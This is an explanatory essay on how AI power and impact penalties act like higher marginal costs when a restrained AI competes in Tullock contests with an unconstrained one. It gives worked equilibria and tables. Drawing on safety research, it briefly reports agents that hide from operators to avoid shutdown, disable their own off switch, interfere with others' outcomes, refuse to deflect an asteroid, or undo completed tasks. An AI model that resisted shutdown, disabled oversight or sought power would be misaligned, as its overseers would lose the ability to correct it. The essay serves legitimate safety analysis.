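# Power penalties as higher marginal costs in contests between restrained and unconstrained agents

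## What are a power penalty and a Tullock contest?

A power penalty is a term in an AI system's objective that lowers the system's score when it gains power, meaning the ability to bring about whatever outcomes it might come to want. A Tullock contest is an economic model of rivals who spend resources to win a prize, where spending more improves a rival's chances but usually doesn't guarantee a win. The first idea comes from AI safety and the second from the economics of conflict. Both apply when an AI system that holds back from acquiring resources has to compete for them with one that does not. The restrained side, or R, has a penalty on impact or power in its objective, while the unconstrained side, or U, does not.

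### Penalties on impact and on power

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the idea a simple general form. One of their examples is an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. A weak system would do roughly what its owners had in mind and improve production. A very powerful one could pursue the same goal by taking control of the Earth's resources for mass production and then launching projects to colonise other planets for more material. A naive version of the goal even requires this, since more paperclips always count as better. Designers could try to list everything the AI must not do, but the list would have to grow with the AI's power. Armstrong and Levinstein instead leave the goal as it is and subtract a charge for changing the world:

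U = u − μR

Here u measures how well the AI does the task, R measures its impact, μ sets the weight on impact, and the AI maximises the total, U. U and R are Armstrong and Levinstein's symbols in this formula only; everywhere else they name the two competitors. Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have an upper limit that the AI can approach without much difficulty, and R to have no limit, so that no number of paperclips could outweigh a very large impact.

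An invented example shows how μ works. On a task scored from 0 to 1, tuning an existing machine scores 0.6 and has an impact of 1. Seizing the region's steel supply scores 1 and has an impact of 50. Doing nothing has a score and an impact of 0. When μ is 0, the AI seizes the steel. When μ is 0.1, seizing the steel is worth 1 − 5 = −4 and tuning is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the AI tunes the machine. When μ is 1, tuning is worth 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the AI does nothing.

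The useful values of μ in this example run from about 0.008 to 0.6, but the range is this wide only because the numbers were chosen to make it so. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a very large μ and lowering it until the AI does something helpful, but they do not think this is especially safe. Designers might lower μ in a million small steps while the AI stays idle, and the next step might skip the useful range and reach the dangerous one. There may also be no useful range. If people would notice, report and react to anything the AI did, every action would have a large impact, and the AI would have to either do nothing or change a great deal.

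Measuring R is a separate difficulty. Armstrong and Levinstein measure impact against a world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. One of their proposals uses millions or even billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and defines R as the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any particular combination of their values. They hope that an AI could not gain great power without changing some of these variables, so that penalizing R would indirectly penalize power.

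In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) measured changes in what the agent could achieve rather than changes in the world. In their method, attainable-utility preservation, designers give the agent its task and a set of other goals, which they can generate at random. For each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each of the other goals after acting, and how well it could achieve them if it did nothing for that step. It adds up the differences, scales the total and subtracts it from its reward. A factory robot that breaks an expensive machine can no longer make many kinds of widget, so breaking the machine lowers its reward even if nobody told it that machines matter.

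The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, even though nobody minds a robot becoming better at the right goal. Turner and his co-authors justify this with the example of shutdown. An agent that hides in the factory to avoid its operators keeps abilities it would have lost if they had switched it off. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding, but a penalty on any change does so strongly, provided that the comparison extends far enough ahead to include the shutdown.

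Penalties on power and penalties on side effects overlap, but they don't always apply to the same actions. A robot that smashes a vase while crossing a room has caused a side effect without becoming more powerful. An AI that quietly copies itself to a second data centre, or earns a large sum and leaves it in a bank, can do much more than before but has changed little in its surroundings. A penalty on side effects would penalise the robot but might miss the AI. Attainable-utility preservation covers some of both, because breakage and accumulation each alter what the agent could do next. However, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that the futures it protects are "the agent's own options". Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), addresses both how to limit agents' impact and how to build agents that do not seek power of their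 own accord.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) treats power aversion as a research problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that some models could estimate how much power other systems are gaining and apply a penalty directly. They also observe that some people will have reasons to build and deploy systems that acquire power, because such systems are more useful. If they are right, restrained systems will probably operate alongside unconstrained ones.

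The difference between the two kinds of penalty matters a lot in a competition. An agent can often win a contract or a stock of computer chips without breaking anything, so a pure side-effect penalty might barely affect it. A power penalty penalizes winning itself, because resources are a large part of power, and the penalty is the same whether the agent would use them well or badly.

### Tullock's formula

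*The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, describes agents who fight over property rights by investing in weapons, bribing judges or hiring lawyers, whereas much of economics studies how people trade what they already own. *An Introduction to Contests* adds patent races, political competition and sports. All of these contests have a prize, at least two rivals, and spending that improves the spender's prospects. A contest success function determines the outcome from the amounts spent.

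The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the best-known such function in 1980, in work on rent-seeking, which is spending aimed at capturing a privilege such as a monopoly licence. If R puts in effort x and U puts in effort y, R's share is

s = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

and U receives the rest, 1 − s. If neither side spends anything, the usual convention gives each half. Effort here can mean money, computing power, staff time or anything else that is costly and improves a side's position.

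The share s can be read as either the fraction of the prize that R takes or the probability that R takes all of it (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013, *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*). The first reading fits a market, which rivals can divide, and the second fits a patent, which normally goes to one of them. The two are equivalent for a side that cares only about its average winnings, since 30 percent of a prize worth 100 and a 30 percent chance of the whole prize both average 30. They differ greatly for a side that minds ending up with nothing, because a share of 0.1 may mean either a secure tenth of the resources or a 90 percent chance of getting none.

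Only the ratio of the efforts matters, which is why *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023) classes Tullock's function among the ratio-form contests. If both sides double their spending, the share stays where it was. This is easiest to see in terms of odds, R's share divided by U's:

s / (1 − s) = (x / y)^r

The exponent r is the contest's decisiveness. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) calls it elasticity, because a 1 percent increase in x raises x^r by about r percent. When r is below 1, the side that spends more gets a less than proportional advantage. When r is 1, the advantage is proportional, as in a lottery where each unit of effort buys one ticket. When r is above 1, the advantage is more than proportional. The table gives the share, or the probability of winning, for the side that spends more.

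| Decisiveness | Share with 10 percent more effort than the rival | Share with twice the rival's effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r = 0.5 | 51.2% | 58.6% |
| r = 1 | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| r = 2 | 54.8% | 80.0% |
| r = 10 | 72.2% | 99.9% |
| All-pay auction | 100% | 100% |

The last row, the all-pay auction, is the formula's limit as r grows without bound. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) defines an all-pay auction as one in which the highest bid, here the highest effort, wins with certainty and the losers still pay their bids. The formula doesn't determine which r fits a given competition. Competition for customers who each decide for themselves, with imperfect information, probably belongs near the top of the table, and a race in which the first to finish takes everything nearer the bottom.

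Effort has a price. In the simplest version each unit costs the same as the one before, c_R for R and c_U for U, and both sides value the prize at V. Their payoffs are then

R: V·s − c_R·x

U: V·(1 − s) − c_U·y

Each side bears the cost of its effort whether it wins or loses. Its material payoff is the value of the prize it wins minus the real resources it spends. A power penalty is counted only in R's objective, not in its material payoff, because the penalty uses no real resources.

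### What the two sides spend

The two sides choose their efforts simultaneously, so neither sees the other's choice before making its own. Because each side's best effort depends on the other's, the standard way to determine both is to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of efforts from which neither side could raise its payoff by changing only its own effort. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, each side chooses one definite effort. In a mixed-strategy equilibrium, at least one side chooses its effort at random, with probabilities such that neither side could gain by changing only its own strategy.

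Take the symmetric case first, with a prize of 100, r = 1 and a cost of 1 per unit of effort on both sides. R's payoff is 100x/(x + y) − x. One more small unit of effort raises R's winnings at the rate 100y/(x + y)² and costs 1, so R should keep adding effort until the two are equal:

(x + y)² = 100y

U's condition is the same with x and y swapped, (x + y)² = 100x. With positive efforts, both conditions hold only if x = y, so 4x² = 100x and x = 25. Each side spends 25, gets half the prize, and is left with 50 − 25 = 25. Together they spend 50, half the value of the prize.

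Neither side can gain by moving away from 25 alone. If U stays at 25, R's payoff drops to about 24.4 if it cuts back to 20 and to about 24.5 if it goes up to 30. At 50, R wins two thirds of the prize but keeps only 16.7. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives an equilibrium formula for any number of contestants at this level of decisiveness and states that there is exactly one pure-strategy equilibrium. With two players who each value the prize at 100, the formula also gives 25.

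Both sides would be better off if they could agree to spend less. At 10 each, they would still split the prize evenly, and each would keep 40. But against a rival who spends 10, the most profitable effort is about 21.6, which leaves the bigger spender with nearly 47. Unless they can enforce the agreement, they gradually return to spending 25 each.

A side that holds back alone also changes its rival's behaviour. If R spends only 9, U's condition gives a best reply of 21, less than the 25 it spent before, because U faces less opposition. U still gets 70 percent of the prize.

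Decisiveness affects how much the sides spend as well as who wins. When costs are 1, the same calculation for other values of r gives each side an effort of rV/4. That is 12.5 at r = 0.5 and 50 at r = 2, where each side spends exactly what it expects to win. At r = 3, the formula gives an effort of 75 for expected winnings of 50, so either side would do better by making no effort. This is why Dari-Mattiacci and his co-authors give r between 0 and 2 as the usual condition for a solution in pure strategies when the two sides are identical. Above 2, the equilibrium has to be mixed.

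The all-pay auction illustrates a mixed equilibrium. No pair of fixed efforts is stable. If R knew that U would spend 40, it would spend 41 and take everything; U would then prefer 42, and so on upwards. Near 100, the side that is behind would rather spend nothing, but then the leader would cut its effort to almost nothing and the other side would come back in. If each side instead draws its effort at random between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely, an effort of x beats the rival's with probability x/100, so it wins x on average and costs x. Every effort in the range then has an expected payoff of zero, and neither side has a reason to prefer one over another. Each side spends 50 on average.

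### A contest with one restrained side

Now suppose that R, but not U, has a power penalty, and everything else stays the same. The penalty subtracts from R's objective when R gains power. Depending on what the penalty measures and against which baseline, R may then act as though its marginal cost of effort were higher than U's, and stop adding effort sooner.

R's share and material payoff need not fall by the same proportion. In the example where R spent 9 instead of 25, its share fell from 50 to 30 percent, but its material payoff fell only from 25 to 21 because R also spent less on effort. U's payoff nearly doubled, from 25 to 49. An agent that cared only about its material payoff might regard this as a small loss, but an agent meant to keep some control of the contested resources would have lost two fifths of its share.

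A contest also differs from the paperclip example in who gets what the restrained agent does not take. When a low-impact AI has no rival, the steel it does not seize stays with its owners. In a contest, whatever R does not win goes to U, which has no power penalty. What does an agent with a power penalty end up with when its rival has none?

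## When does a power penalty act like a higher marginal cost?

Whether a power penalty acts like a higher marginal cost depends on what the penalty measures, which the word "power" doesn't specify. Tarsney (2025) proves in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that if power means something useful for a very wide range of goals, nobody can rank all of an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent ultimately wants. A stock of computer chips might be worth more than a mining licence to an agent with one goal, and less to an agent with another. A contest over a single resource avoids most of this difficulty, because an agent with more of the resource can do everything it could have done with less. R's designers still have to choose what to penalise, such as the effort R puts in, the share it wins, or the effective power it brings to the contest.

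Neither Armstrong and Levinstein nor Turner and colleagues put their penalties into a contest, so the translations below come from algebra on the Tullock payoffs, not from their papers.

### Effort, share and effective power

Suppose that R's penalty is λ for each unit of effort. Its objective is then

V·s − c_R·x − λ·x = V·s − (c_R + λ)·x

An agent with no penalty whose effort really cost c_R + λ per unit would have the same objective, so the two would choose the same effort against any rival. The cost ratio, which is R's marginal cost including the penalty divided by U's, is

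κ = (c_R + λ) / c_U

This translation is exact and works at every level of decisiveness. If both true costs are 1 and λ is 1, κ is 2.

When r is 1, the conditions for the symmetric contest still hold with the new costs: V·y/(x + y)² = c_R + λ for R and V·x/(x + y)² = c_U for U. Dividing the first by the second gives y/x = κ, so R's share is 1/(1 + κ). With a prize of 100 and a κ of 2, R puts in 11.1 units of effort and U 22.2, and R wins a third of the prize.

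The penalty resembles a higher cost only in its effect on R's choices. An agent whose effort really cost 2 per unit would also put in 11.1 units and win 33.3, but it would use up 22.2 in resources and keep 11.1. R uses up only 11.1 in real resources and keeps 22.2. Treating the penalty as an ordinary cost therefore predicts R's share correctly but underestimates its material payoff.

Now suppose that the penalty applies to the share R wins:

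V·s − λ·s − c_R·x = (V − λ)·s − c_R·x

R's effort costs the same as before, but the prize is worth only V − λ to it. To express this as a cost ratio, multiply the whole objective by V/(V − λ). As long as λ is less than V, this is a positive number, and multiplying an objective by a positive number doesn't change which effort is best. R's value for the prize is then V again, and its marginal cost is c_R·V/(V − λ). With equal true costs,

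κ = V / (V − λ)

For a prize of 100, a λ of 50 gives a κ of 2 and the same efforts as in the previous example. But κ is 10 when λ is 90 and 100 when λ is 99, and it becomes infinite when λ reaches 100. R then has nothing to gain from winning and makes no effort. Under an effort penalty, κ rises linearly with λ, so it remains finite for any finite λ.

Turner and colleagues found a similar threshold in small grid worlds without a rival. Their agents got a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, but this also ended the episode, and the agent lost its ability to achieve anything else. After scaling, the penalty for this loss was exactly λ, so reaching the goal was worth 1 − λ. Agents with λ above 1 never went to the goal.

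Effort and share penalties also differ in how they respond to the size of the prize. If the prize grows from 100 to 300, an effort penalty of 1 still gives a κ of 2. With a share penalty of 50, κ falls from 2 to 300/250 = 1.2, and R's share rises from 33 to 45 percent. A share penalty set for small contracts may therefore do little when R competes for a large one, unless designers scale λ with the prize.

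Effective power matters when the two sides are not equally good at turning spending into results. In their survey of unequal contests, Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2023), in *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, multiply each player's effort by a number that represents its ability. Write a for R's capability advantage, the units of effective effort it gets from one unit of spending where U gets one. R's effective power is z = a·x, and z takes the place of x in Tullock's formula. A unit of z costs R c_R/a in real resources, so a penalty on z gives

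κ = (c_R/a + λ) / c_U

If the designers had penalised effort instead, a unit of z would have cost R (c_R + λ)/a, so greater capability would have reduced the penalty as well as the true cost. Suppose both true costs are 1, λ is 1, and R is four times as capable as U. The effort penalty gives a κ of 0.5, so R has the lower cost. The penalty on effective power gives a κ of 1.25, so U still has the lower cost, because capability reduces only the c_R/a part of R's cost.

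### Cost and value as one handicap

Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues distinguish a contestant's strength, meaning its returns to effort, from its motivation, meaning how much it values the prize. A share penalty reduces R's motivation, while an effort penalty raises its marginal cost of effort without changing its motivation. The two penalties can still have the same effect on R's behaviour, because that behaviour depends only on the ratio of its cost to its value.

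Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, derive this for any number of players when r is 1. If player i values the prize at v and pays c per unit of effort, its equilibrium effort is

x = α·[1 − (c/v)·α]

where α is the total effort of all the players. If the bracket is negative, the player spends nothing. Cost and value enter only as c/v, and α depends only on the players' ratios too. Doubling both a player's cost and its value therefore leaves everyone's effort unchanged.

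The paper also has a counterpart to the designer of a power penalty, a coordinator with several subordinates in a contest. The coordinator can't dictate their efforts, but it can choose how much each of them values the prize. Because it wants to win, it gives higher valuations to subordinates with higher costs, which makes them compete harder. A designer who installs a share penalty instead lowers the agent's valuation.

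*Strategically equivalent contests* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2014) defines two contests as strategically equivalent if they produce the same best responses. In its two-player model with r equal to 1, the prize affects a player's best response only through the difference between the player's value for winning and value for losing, divided by the player's marginal cost. The paper also notes that strategically equivalent contests can have different payoffs, as with the 22.2 and 11.1 above. A rule that counted only half of R's effort would be another example, because R would still win a third of the prize but would have to spend 22.2 to do so.

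The equivalence can also hold when each unit of effort costs more than the last. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) covers the case where effort costs c·x^γ, with the same γ of at least 1 for both sides. Measuring effort in units of x^γ makes costs linear again and changes the decisiveness from r to r/γ. If R's penalty is λ·x^γ, κ is still (c_R + λ)/c_U. For example, when true costs rise with the square of effort, a contest with r = 2 behaves like one with linear costs and r = 1. If only the penalty is quadratic, no single κ describes R.

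The equilibrium also assumes that U knows R has a penalty. Suppose U mistakes R for an unconstrained rival with equal costs and spends 25. With a κ of 2, R's best reply is about 10.4, which wins 29 percent of the prize instead of 33. The penalty still translates exactly into a cost, but R gets less because U has misjudged R.

### How the baseline affects defence

A penalty on R's share needs a baseline, which is the state of the world that R's power is compared with. If the penalty is λ times the difference between R's share and a baseline share b, the choice of b doesn't affect R's incentives, because λ·b is a constant. The baseline matters when a penalty treats gains and losses differently, or applies to a change in either direction, because R's incentives then shift where its share equals b.

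Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world where nobody ever turned the AI on. If U would take everything in that world, R's baseline share is zero and everything R holds counts as its impact, even resources that its owners had before the contest and R only kept U from taking. R's penalty is then λ·s, which discourages defence as much as conquest, and κ is V/(V − λ) when true costs are equal. If R's owners could have held on to 40 percent without R, R could keep 40 percent without a penalty.

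Armstrong and Levinstein describe a similar problem in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and people ask a low-impact AI to aim the laser that would deflect it. The AI refuses because saving the planet would make the world enormously different from how it would be if the AI were off. Their solution is to have two AIs each calculate one coordinate while assuming the other is inactive. They add that this doesn't work for robots that can see each other.

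If the baseline is the starting state instead, R can keep what it already has without a penalty. The table shows R's equilibrium share of a prize of 100 when r and both true costs are 1 and λ is 50. The whole prize is at stake, so a large initial holding helps R only by lowering its penalty.

| What the penalty applies to | R starts with 20% | R starts with 50% | R starts with 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
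| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Everything R holds (AI never turned on, U takes all) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Gains from the starting share | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Losses from the starting share | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Changes in either direction | 33% | 50% | 60% |

When R starts with half the prize, the same λ reduces its share by a third under one baseline but does not reduce it under the other. The 60 percent entries come from R's stronger incentive to avoid losses. Below its starting share, R values each part of the prize at V + λ, because losing it also incurs a penalty. Its κ is then 100/150, so it gets a larger share than it would with no penalty.

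A penalty on losses can even offset a real cost disadvantage. Suppose that R's true cost is 2, U's is 1, r is 1 and the prize is 100. Without a penalty, R wins a third of the prize. If R instead starts with half the prize and faces a λ of 100 on any loss of share, it values the prize at 200 below one half. That is twice U's value, which cancels R's doubled cost. Both sides put in 25 units of effort and R keeps its half. R has no reason to go further, because above one half it again values the prize at only 100. Adding a penalty on gains would not change the result. But R's 25 units of effort cost 50, the same as its half of the prize is worth, so its material payoff is zero, compared with 11.1 without the penalty.

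These figures assume that the sides can divide the prize. If one side must take all of it and R starts with half, winning and losing both change R's share by one half. A penalty that depends on the final outcome and applies to change in either direction then has no effect on R's effort. In the last example, a penalty on losses alone would raise R's value for the prize from 100 to 150 instead of 200, giving R a 43 percent chance of winning.

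Experiments without a contest support the claim that a starting-state baseline encourages defence. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) trained agents in a simple grid world of a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal square and can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. They tested attainable utility and a related measure, relative reachability, which tracks how easily the agent can still reach other states of the world. With either measure, the agent took the dish off the belt when the baseline was the starting state, but left the dish alone when the baseline was what happens if the agent does nothing.

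Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference and consider it a fault, since the person should get the sushi. Turner and colleagues also found it in a test where a pallet moves towards a person. Of the penalties they compared, only the one with a starting-state baseline led the agent to block the pallet. In a contest, R would defend its share through this kind of interference, which prevents another agent from making a change. Neither experiment included a rival that could respond by trying harder, so the results support the direction of the effect but not the sizes in the table.

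An inaction baseline can cause a different problem after R has won. In another of the grid worlds that Krakovna and colleagues used, the agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it breaks. With an inaction baseline, many of their penalised agents collected the reward and then put the vase back, because an intact vase differed from the world in which they did nothing. With this kind of penalty, R could have a reason to win the prize and then give it to U, if it were rewarded at the moment of winning and penalised for as long as it held the resources.

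Turner and colleagues avoid this because their baseline is inaction for a single step. If U could seize everything while R paused for one step, defending would incur as large a penalty as under the inaction baseline. If U could take only 2 percent of the prize, the penalty would be much smaller, but R would incur it at every step while the threat lasted. As in the shutdown example, the penalty also depends on how far ahead the comparison extends.

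### Penalties that do not work as a cost

Some penalties don't raise R's marginal cost at all. If R's penalty applies to its net gain, meaning its winnings minus its spending, its objective is

(1 − λ)·(V·s − c_R·x)

For any λ below 1, this is the objective without a penalty, scaled down, so R competes as hard as before. A tax on pure profit leaves a firm's best decision unchanged for the same reason. Attainable-utility preservation could come close to this case if all of R's other goals depended on its total resources, since spending would lower its ability to achieve them and winning would raise it. Designers who want the penalty to restrain R would have to base it on R's winnings without subtracting what R spent.

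A penalty that counts only losses of ability has a similar weakness. If the baseline is a world in which R has nothing, R cannot fall below it, so R never incurs the penalty, however much it wins. As the shutdown example predicts, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with an inaction baseline disabled their own off switch when the penalty covered only decreases, but not when it covered changes in either direction. They also note that penalising every change can prevent an agent from making improvements that people want.

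Penalties on irreversible side effects raise R's costs only if competing causes irreversible damage. Buying chips or winning a contract may cause none, and then κ is c_R/c_U. If competing causes damage, R can sometimes avoid it by changing its methods. Suppose R can use a method that costs 1 per unit of effort and pollutes a river, or a clean method that costs 1.3, and U's cost is 1. A penalty on pollution acts like a higher marginal cost up to 0.3 per unit of effort. Under any larger penalty, R uses the clean method and κ is 1.3.

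The size of the damage may not matter either. Krakovna and colleagues criticise the unreachability measure, which penalises an agent according to how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. If the agent can never return, the penalty is at its maximum, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Such a penalty would act as an entry fee in a contest. In the symmetric contest for a prize of 100, where each side keeps 25, R would accept any fee below 25 and then compete as hard as it would without a penalty. A higher fee could keep it out altogether.

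A hard prohibition doesn't act like a higher marginal cost, because no prize is large enough to make R break it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that must never do anything irreversible, so it can't break the eggs for an omelette, however large the reward. An R with a share penalty of 50 values the prize at V − 50, so it competes harder as the prize grows. If its designers forbid it to hold more than 30 percent of the resources, it stops at 30 percent whether the prize is worth 100 or a million. Below that limit, its marginal cost is the same as without the rule, so a single κ cannot describe the rule.

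## How much does each side spend, and what share does it get?

When a single cost ratio κ describes R's penalty, κ and the decisiveness r determine R's share. Those two values, together with the prize and U's cost, determine how much each side spends.

### Solving for the equilibrium

As in the symmetric contest, each side adds effort until one more small unit gains it only what the unit costs, which is c_R + λ for R and c_U for U. For any r, the two conditions are

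rV·x^(r−1)·y^r / (x^r + y^r)² = c_R + λ

rV·x^r·y^(r−1) / (x^r + y^r)² = c_U

The left sides are almost identical. Dividing the first condition by the second cancels everything except

y / x = (c_R + λ) / c_U = κ

So U puts in κ times as much effort as R. Putting this ratio into Tullock's formula gives R's share:

s = 1 / (1 + κ^r)

To find the efforts themselves, multiply U's condition by y. The left side becomes rV·s·(1 − s) and the right side becomes c_U·y, U's total spending. Replacing s with the formula above gives

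y = rVκ^r / [c_U(1 + κ^r)²]

x = y / κ

Multiplying R's condition by x produces the same left side, so (c_R + λ)·x equals c_U·y. The two sides therefore have equal total costs, provided that R's total includes the penalty. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* derives this equality for players whose costs are all real. It holds because a 1 percent increase in either side's effort moves the odds by about r percent, so it is worth the same to both. In equilibrium that increase must also cost both the same, and since it costs each side 1 percent of its total, the totals must be equal. The penalty uses no resources, so if the two sides' true marginal costs are equal, R's real spending is 1/κ of U's.

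Conditions like these can also hold at a point that is not a side's best choice, but not when r is at most 1. Each extra unit of effort then adds less to a side's share than the unit before, so its payoff has a single peak. Neither side can be idle in equilibrium, because its rival could then win everything with a tiny effort and would always prefer a smaller one. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* proves that when r is at most 1, the pure equilibrium above is the only equilibrium at every cost ratio. For higher r, the formulas hold only if the two sides are not too unequal.

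### What happens as the penalty grows

The table applies the formulas to a prize of 100, with r = 1 and a true cost of 1 per unit of effort for each side. The penalty is on effort, so κ = 1 + λ.

| Cost ratio κ | Penalty λ | R spends | U spends | R's share | R's material payoff | U's material payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 1 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 33.3% | 22.2 | 44.4 |
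| 4 | 3 | 4 | 16 | 20% | 16 | 64 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 10% | 9 | 81 |

In the third row, for example, U spends 100·4/(1 + 4)² = 16 and R spends a quarter of that. Penalties of 50, 75 and 88.9 on the share R wins would also produce the last three rows.

R's effort falls faster than U's. At a κ of 4, R has cut its effort by 84 percent and U by 36 percent. How much U cuts back depends on where the contest started. Corchón points out that a contestant's best reply can rise and then fall as the opponent's effort grows. With these numbers, U's best reply to an effort of x is √(100x) − x, which peaks when x is 25. When x is very small, U can win most of the prize with little effort. As x grows towards 25, U has to spend more to hold its position. Beyond 25, extra effort would gain U too little to justify the cost, so U reduces its effort.

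U's reply to R's effort peaks at the effort R chooses when there is no penalty, so a small penalty barely changes U's effort. At a κ of 1.1, R's effort drops from 25 to 22.7, while U's drops only from 25 to 24.9, and R's share falls to 47.6 percent. Any penalty reduces R's share, but U reduces its effort noticeably only when R has fallen well behind.

When the penalty is large, R stays in the contest only because U spends less in response. If U kept spending 25 whatever R did, R's first unit of effort would raise its winnings at a rate of 100/25 = 4. With a κ of 4, that would only just cover the cost of the unit, and every later unit would gain less, so R would spend nothing and win nothing. Because U drops to 16, R finds it worthwhile to spend 4 and wins a fifth of the prize. In practice, U may not cut its spending this way. *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* found that participants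 in laboratory contests invested as much against a weaker opponent as against an equal one.

Total spending falls from 50 to 33.3, then to 20 and to 10. At these costs it equals V/(1 + κ), which is also the value of what R wins. R's material payoff is its winnings minus its own spending, so it equals U's spending in every row. This equality depends on r being 1 and the true costs being equal.

Inequality between the two sides may not explain the fall in total spending. The standard explanation from contest theory is the discouragement effect, in which the weaker player (the underdog) gains less from trying and cuts its effort, which lets the stronger player (the favourite) cut its own. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue that this explanation has no robust theoretical basis, at least in contests where both sides choose their efforts once.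 In their framework, inequality can raise or lower total effort depending on how the modeller introduces it, including when the inequality is in marginal costs.

For r = 1, their formula for total effort amounts to

x + y = V / (c_R + λ + c_U)

Total effort depends only on the sum of the two sides' marginal costs. A penalty of 1 on R alone brings that sum to 3 and total effort to 33.3. A penalty of 0.5 on each side gives the same sum and the same total effort, but the sides then split the prize evenly and each keeps 33.3. The one-sided penalty therefore reduces spending because it raises the average marginal cost of effort. The inequality it creates affects how the sides divide the prize but does not reduce spending further.

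R's penalty lets U win more of the prize while spending less. Without a penalty, U would accept an even split of the prize in place of the contest, since 50 is better than 25. Corchón calculates that a player who values the prize more than its rival does better in the contest than with a free half only when its valuation is more than 1 + √2 (about 2.41) times the rival's. The same threshold applies to κ. At a κ of 2, U gets 44.4 from the contest and should still take the split, but at a κ of 4 it gets 64 and should refuse. R would always prefer the even split, but a heavy enough penalty on R makes U unwilling to agree to it.

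### When R starts out ahead

In the 1990s, economists studied how rivals respond to such differences, but mainly differences in motivation or ability. Baik's *Effort levels in contests with two asymmetric players* (1994) examines two players who differ in how much they value the prize, in their ability to turn effort into a probability of winning, or in both. Nti's *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations* (1999) varies valuations and the decisiveness of the contest. Neither paper makes marginal cost the source of the difference. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues cite a 2007 paper by Ryvkin for that approach.

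The findings on valuations also apply to penalties, because a player's behaviour depends on the ratio of its cost to the value it places on the prize. Baik and Nti mostly describe what happens as a player values the prize more. A penalty has the same effect as lowering R's valuation, so the effects they describe are reversed.

Nti finds that raising the underdog's valuation makes both players increase their effort, while raising the favourite's makes the favourite increase its effort and the underdog reduce its own. Baik finds the same turning point at what he calls the even contest, where each player has an equal chance of winning. A penalty on R affects effort as a lower valuation would, so R cuts its effort. U also cuts its effort if R is level or behind, as in the table, but increases it if R is ahead.

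Suppose R's true cost is 0.5 per unit of effort and U's is 1, with a prize of 100 and r = 1 as before. Without a penalty, κ is 0.5, R puts in 44.4 units of effort, U puts in 22.2, and R wins two thirds of the prize. A penalty of 0.5 per unit raises κ to 1, and each side then puts in 25. U's effort rises because U now has a better chance and each unit of its effort gains more. U's effort starts to fall only when the penalty goes above 0.5. At a penalty of 1.5, κ is 2 and U is back at 22.2, while R's share has dropped from two thirds to one third. Someone who compared only U's spending at penalties of 0 and 1.5 might conclude that the penalty had made no difference.

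The effect of R's penalty on U's payoff has no such turning point. Nti finds that a player's expected profit falls when its competitor's valuation rises, so U always gains when a penalty lowers R's valuation. Nti also finds that a player's profit rises with its own valuation. Profit in Nti's model is what the player maximises, which for R corresponds to the score inside its objective, so this result doesn't imply that R's material payoff falls when its valuation does. At a κ of 2 in the first table, R's score has fallen from 25 to 11.1, but its material payoff is still 22.2.

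Ability affects effort differently from valuation and cost, although ability and cost are nearly interchangeable for predicting shares. A note in Nti groups them, listing Baik's 1994 article among the work on "abilities or costs". Suppose R has no penalty but each unit of its effort counts only half as much as U's. R again wins a third of the prize and U again spends 22.2, but R now also spends 22.2 and keeps only 11.1. Baik shows that both players reduce their efforts when one becomes stronger than the other, starting from an even contest, and in Tullock's formula with r = 1 they reduce them by the same amount. Designers who restrained R by making it less competent would therefore give up as much of the prize as with the penalty, and R would waste twice as much effort.

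*Two-Player Asymmetric Contests with Ratio-Form Contest Success Functions* (Baik 2004) shows that both players spend the same fraction of their own valuations, and that this fraction is never greater than the smaller of their two chances of winning. With a share penalty of 50, R values the prize at 50 and spends 11.1, while U values it at 100 and spends 22.2. Each spends about 22 percent of its valuation, which is below R's 33 percent chance of winning. So when R's share is a tenth, U wins the other nine tenths by spending at most a tenth of the prize's value.

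### A less decisive contest

The same cost ratios have smaller effects when effort has less influence on the outcome. In this table, the prize is still 100 and both true costs are still 1, but r is only 0.5.

| Cost ratio κ | R spends | U spends | R's share | R's material payoff | U's material payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 50% | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 12.1 | 41.4% | 35.4 | 46.4 |
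| 4 | 2.8 | 11.1 | 33.3% | 30.6 | 55.6 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 9.4 | 25% | 24.0 | 65.6 |

At r = 0.5, U still puts in κ times as much effort as R, but a given lead in effort wins less of the prize than at r = 1. Each side gets the share it would get at r = 1 if κ were replaced by √κ. When κ is 9, for example, R gets a quarter of the prize instead of a tenth.

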